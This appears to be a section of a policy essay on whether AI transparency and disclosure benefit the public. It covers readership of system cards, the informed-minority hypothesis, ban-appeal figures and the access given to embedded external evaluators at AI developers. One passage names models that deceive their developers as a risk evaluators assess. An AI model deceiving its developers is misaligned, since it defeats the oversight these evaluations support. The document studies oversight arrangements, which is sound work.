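Ben-Shahar and Schneider are the best-known critics of disclosure. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they found several hundred laws in California, Michigan and Illinois that require disclosure, and reviewed research on whether such laws help people make better decisions. They concluded that disclosure usually fails because too many things have to go right. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it properly, and people have to get it, understand it and apply it to their choice. A modest chance of failure at each step adds up over the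 whole process, as it does over the stages of a challenge.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosure laws can displace better regulation. A legislature that has required a company to publish something may consider the problem solved.

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) were more hopeful, arguing in *Full Disclosure* that disclosure works when people can fit the information into their everyday choices and companies notice that those choices have changed. A favourite example is the hygiene grade that restaurants in Los Angeles County have displayed since 1998. Diners can read an A or a C in a second, and restaurant owners can see customers walking away.

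However, the evidence for this example has weakened. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that the grades reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) repeated the analysis with more data and could not confirm the result. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway.

Other scholars accept much of the criticism but reject the conclusion. *Disclosure as Distribution* points out that partial success is not failure, and that disclosure can have "dynamic" benefits when companies improve their products because they have to publish information about them. *TMI?* calls for testing which disclosures work instead of presuming that disclosure does not work. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects to treating the long terms that companies write to protect themselves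 as if they were government-designed disclosures.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism concerns standard information given to people who face a choice, such as borrowers or patients. It applies well to a consumer who comes across a system card while choosing a chatbot. It applies much less to an emergency agency that receives an incident report, because reading such reports is part of the agency's job.

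### Who reads them?

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read at most a small part. Opening the agreement took almost no effort, so Bakos and colleagues concluded that the obstacle was reading and understanding it.

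This is direct evidence only about software licences. No study seems to have measured who reads system cards or how well different readers understand them. The cards are long, and the one for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, ran to 120 pages. Journalists and researchers summarise them, so people can learn about a serious problem without reading the card.

AI assistants can also summarise disclosures, but a Dallas trial of a chatbot for property tax appeals suggests that better-off people may gain more from such help.

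Even expert readers have trouble with the published material. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a standard format for AI test results, based partly on interviews with people who use them. Almost all the interviewees worried about whether they could reproduce the results. The format offers a research view, which lists the missing technical details, and a summary view, which might say only "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." One participant said having the information in one place saved a huge amount of time, but the interviews did not test whether an ordinary consumer would understand the summary or choose differently after reading it.

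Businesses also find that system cards omit information they need. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), most cards describe the model and leave out the rest of the system, such as how it keeps customers' data apart, what it logs and who can access it. Few developers update their cards to record failures and fixes after release. A sophisticated principal can at least ask the developer's sales staff about these omissions before signing a contract.

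Documents can also harm people who did not read them. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies of people who had signed a contract after being deceived. Clauses they had never read still harmed them psychologically when they discovered the deception. In one scenario, described in a review on the law site Jotwell, a seller advertised a car loan as free of fees, but the terms required a $3 fee with every payment, which added up to hundreds of dollars. In the reviewer's summary, people feel "subservient to the fine print".

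If a user complains about an AI product and the company replies that page 80 of a published document mentions the problem, the user may feel foolish and drop the complaint, whether or not the document is a good legal defence. A corporate customer's lawyer would be less likely to give up.

### Do informed customers get better treatment?

Business customers of the large US developers generally get better terms than consumers.

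| | Consumers | Businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Use of conversations to train models | Often allowed unless the person opts out | Generally not allowed unless the business agrees |
| Control over the model | Personal settings and instructions | Instructions that apply to all users, a choice of model versions, access controls and logs |
| Support | Help pages, chatbots and forms | Named contacts for large accounts |
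| Contract | Standard terms | Large customers can negotiate; some contracts cover the cost of copyright claims |

In August 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that it would train models on consumers' conversations unless they opted out, but the change did not apply to business customers' data. Opting out takes a few seconds, so even among consumers, the setting benefits those who know about it and object to the training.

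This shows that organisations get better treatment, but not that they get it by reading published information. They spend more and have trade secrets to protect, so they would keep their bargaining power and probably still demand confidentiality even if developers stopped publishing system cards or any other information. A direct test of the premise would compare similar customers who did and did not use published information. Property tax appeals come closer to such a test, though only by analogy, because business owners in Cook County used public valuations to win large reductions.

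Account bans are one of the few areas where a developer publishes figures on how its users contest decisions. According to Anthropic's support pages, banned Claude users can appeal by logging in with the banned account and filling out a form. The table comes from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and earlier editions.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
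| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans in the second half of 2025, about 3% of appeals, and 42,000 in the first half of 2026, about 11%. Bans had risen nearly eightfold by then, so its detection systems may have been making more mistakes, but reviewers may also have become more lenient.

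Many of the 96% of banned users who did not appeal may have had no good case, for example because they were spammers or had opened several accounts. But if just 1% of the 11 million bans without an appeal in early 2026 were wrong, about 110,000 people or organisations lost their accounts by mistake, more than twice the number who got their accounts back.

The figures don't separate bans made by software from those made by staff, or business accounts from personal ones. Anthropic could make them far more useful by publishing appeal and reversal rates by account type (free, paid and business). If businesses appealed three times as often as other users and won twice as often, that would be direct evidence that governing AI through transparency favours sophisticated principals.

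### When an informed minority protects everyone

Even a few people who read the terms might protect everyone else. Economists call this the informed-minority hypothesis. In a competitive market, a company avoids harmful terms because it would lose the customers who notice them.

Suppose that a firm earns 10 from each customer. It is considering a harmful term, such as a right to sell people's conversations, that would earn it an extra *g* per customer. A share *s* of customers would notice and leave. With the term, the firm earns 10 + *g* from each of those who stay, so the term pays only if

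(1 − *s*)(10 + *g*) > 10, which means that *g* > 10*s* / (1 − *s*).

| Share of customers who notice | Extra profit needed per remaining customer |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 30% | 4.3 |

For example, a firm might earn 10 from each of its 1,000 customers, or 10,000 in total. Adding an unfavourable term would raise its earnings to 11 per customer, but 100 customers would notice the term and leave. The firm would then earn only 9,900 from the remaining 900, so it leaves the term out. The 100 informed customers therefore protect the other 900.

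The protection disappears if the firm can offer informed customers separate terms. It then keeps the 100 informed customers on the old terms and imposes the new term on the other 900, earning 100 × 10 + 900 × 11 = 10,900. Average profit per customer is 10 + (1 − *s*)*g*, so the firm gains from imposing the term on uninformed customers whenever *g* is above zero and not everyone is informed.

The table's top row uses the share of shoppers who opened a software licence. At that level, a term pays if it adds more than 0.02 to a profit of 10. Bakos and colleagues concluded that their results cast doubt on the informed-minority mechanism, at least for software. But more shoppers could notice a bad term than read the licence, because some hear about it from a newspaper or a friend.

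A few large customers could also have a disproportionate influence on a firm's terms. Suppose that 1% of customers are informed businesses worth 1,000 each to the firm, while everyone else is worth 10. Losing the businesses would cost the firm an average of 10 per customer, so to be profitable the term would have to add more than about 10.1 for each of the others, roughly doubling what the firm earns from them. Sophisticated principals would therefore protect everyone else very well if all customers had the same terms.

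### What AI developers can and cannot separate

Whether the benefit spreads to other users of AI therefore depends on what a developer can vary between customers. Training largely determines how often a model invents facts and how easily an attacker can trick it, and free users often share a model with large companies. If businesses refuse to buy a model that makes up legal cases, the developer has to improve it, and a tenant using the same model to write to a landlord gets the improvement too. Similarly, a restaurant that cleans its kitchen to earn an A also benefits customers who never look at the grade.

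Developers can easily vary data use, support, appeals and advertising between customers. A developer can promise confidentiality to a law firm in one contract and train on a student's conversations under another. It can also give paying customers a better model than free users get, so even improvements in quality don't always reach everyone.

Behaviour rules fall in between. They apply to everyone who uses a model, and they can set minimum protections that a business cannot take away from its users. But they also give the business more control than the user, and a business with skilled engineers will make better use of that control.

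The informed-minority model also assumes that the people a term harms are customers who can leave. A loan applicant did not choose the bank's software and cannot switch it. The bank might study every published test and buy the system that best predicts which borrowers will default. This would help careful borrowers whom a worse system would have refused, since the bank loses money by turning them away. But clear reasons and quick reviews cost the bank money, so the bank's choice would not help applicants who want them, and a well-informed principal may act against the interests of decision subjects.

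No study has tested whether informed buyers of AI protect other users. This premise is based on the arithmetic above, research into software licences, and differences between business and consumer contracts.

### Evaluators who read on the public's behalf

Outside evaluators could give the public some of the benefits of reading what AI companies disclose, without the work. Specialists have tested unreleased models for years, and OpenAI says it has supported this since it launched GPT-4. In early 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Embedded evaluators go further and work inside the company.

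Anthropic began giving METR's staff access similar to an employee's in October 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Evaluators are meant to see that information and publish their conclusions. *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that six METR staff received roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic does not pay METR. It can require some redactions but cannot veto a report.

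The first results show the value and the limits of this arrangement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

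METR had read a private version of the same risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic said its research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two, with a note that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Members of the public could not have learned this from the published report, however carefully they read it.

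OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out their terms, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further conditions.

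| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to the internal risk team's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Limits on publication | Some redactions, no veto | Redactions; OpenAI must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently | Redactions; no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
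| Right to describe the limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says in its announcement that its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

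By early December, OpenAI and Apollo, one of its assessors, were disagreeing publicly. Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had reduced the work to "one part of one model's training", according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. The public learned of the dispute because Apollo had kept the right to discuss the limits on its work. This right is valuable to readers who cannot check the evidence themselves, because knowing the limits helps them judge how much to trust a report.

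Evaluators cannot make a company act on what they find. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking supervision expert, rejects the comparison in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese report of a CNBC story. Bank examiners can order a bank to stop an activity or change its managers, while AI evaluators can only investigate and report. Hill argues that if the company chooses the evaluators and decides what they see, they look much like an internal compliance department. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, agrees that evaluators have no veto, but says they can force the developer to make an informed decision about a risk by recording it before release.

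Most of these assessments concern dangers to society as a whole, such as models that deceive their developers. If an evaluator's warning leads to a safer model, people who have never heard of the evaluator benefit as much as anyone. The premise that benefits do not spread is therefore weakest for these assessments.

Evaluators have so far given much less attention to whether people with little money or education get worse treatment. This could depend on who takes part in evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic values Accenture's understanding of how businesses use AI, which is useful but comes from clients who are sophisticated principals. An organisation that advises welfare claimants would notice different faults.

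### Fixed standards and liability also have winners and losers

A fixed standard protects people who have never heard of it. If a law bans the harmful term in the example above, and the expected penalty exceeds the firm's gain, the term is unprofitable even if nobody reads it. This holds whether or not the firm can separate its customers.

Complying with standards costs money, though, and companies may pass that cost on to users. If compliance adds $2 a month to a subscription, it takes a larger share of income from a person on $1,500 a month than from a person on $15,000. A company might cut back its free service instead. Hill points out that constant supervision is expensive for banks, and that this expense can strengthen large companies and make it harder for smaller competitors to enter the market. Large companies can also pay specialists to take part when officials write the standard,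 much as Galanter's "repeat players" work to change legal rules.

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to prevent harm to everyone. But compensation often depends on lost earnings. Suppose an AI product puts one customer in 1,000 out of work for a year. Half of its customers earn $100,000 and half earn $30,000. The expected compensation is $100 for each high earner and $30 for each low earner. If the company raises everyone's price by the average, $65, the increase is more than twice what low earners can expect to receive.

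That calculation assumes everyone claims. If low earners claim only half as often, their expected compensation falls to $15 while the price increase falls only to $57.50. The evidence on injured patients makes a gap in claim rates plausible, but nobody has measured it for harm caused by AI. Low earners would still benefit if the threat of lawsuits made the product safer.

Both alternatives still depend on disclosure. A regulator cannot enforce a safety standard without seeing test results, and a claimant has to prove what went wrong. The families suing UnitedHealth needed a court order to get documents about how its prediction tool works, more than two years after filing their case. Published test results showing that a developer knew about a fault could shorten such a dispute, and the claimant's lawyer could read the results for them.
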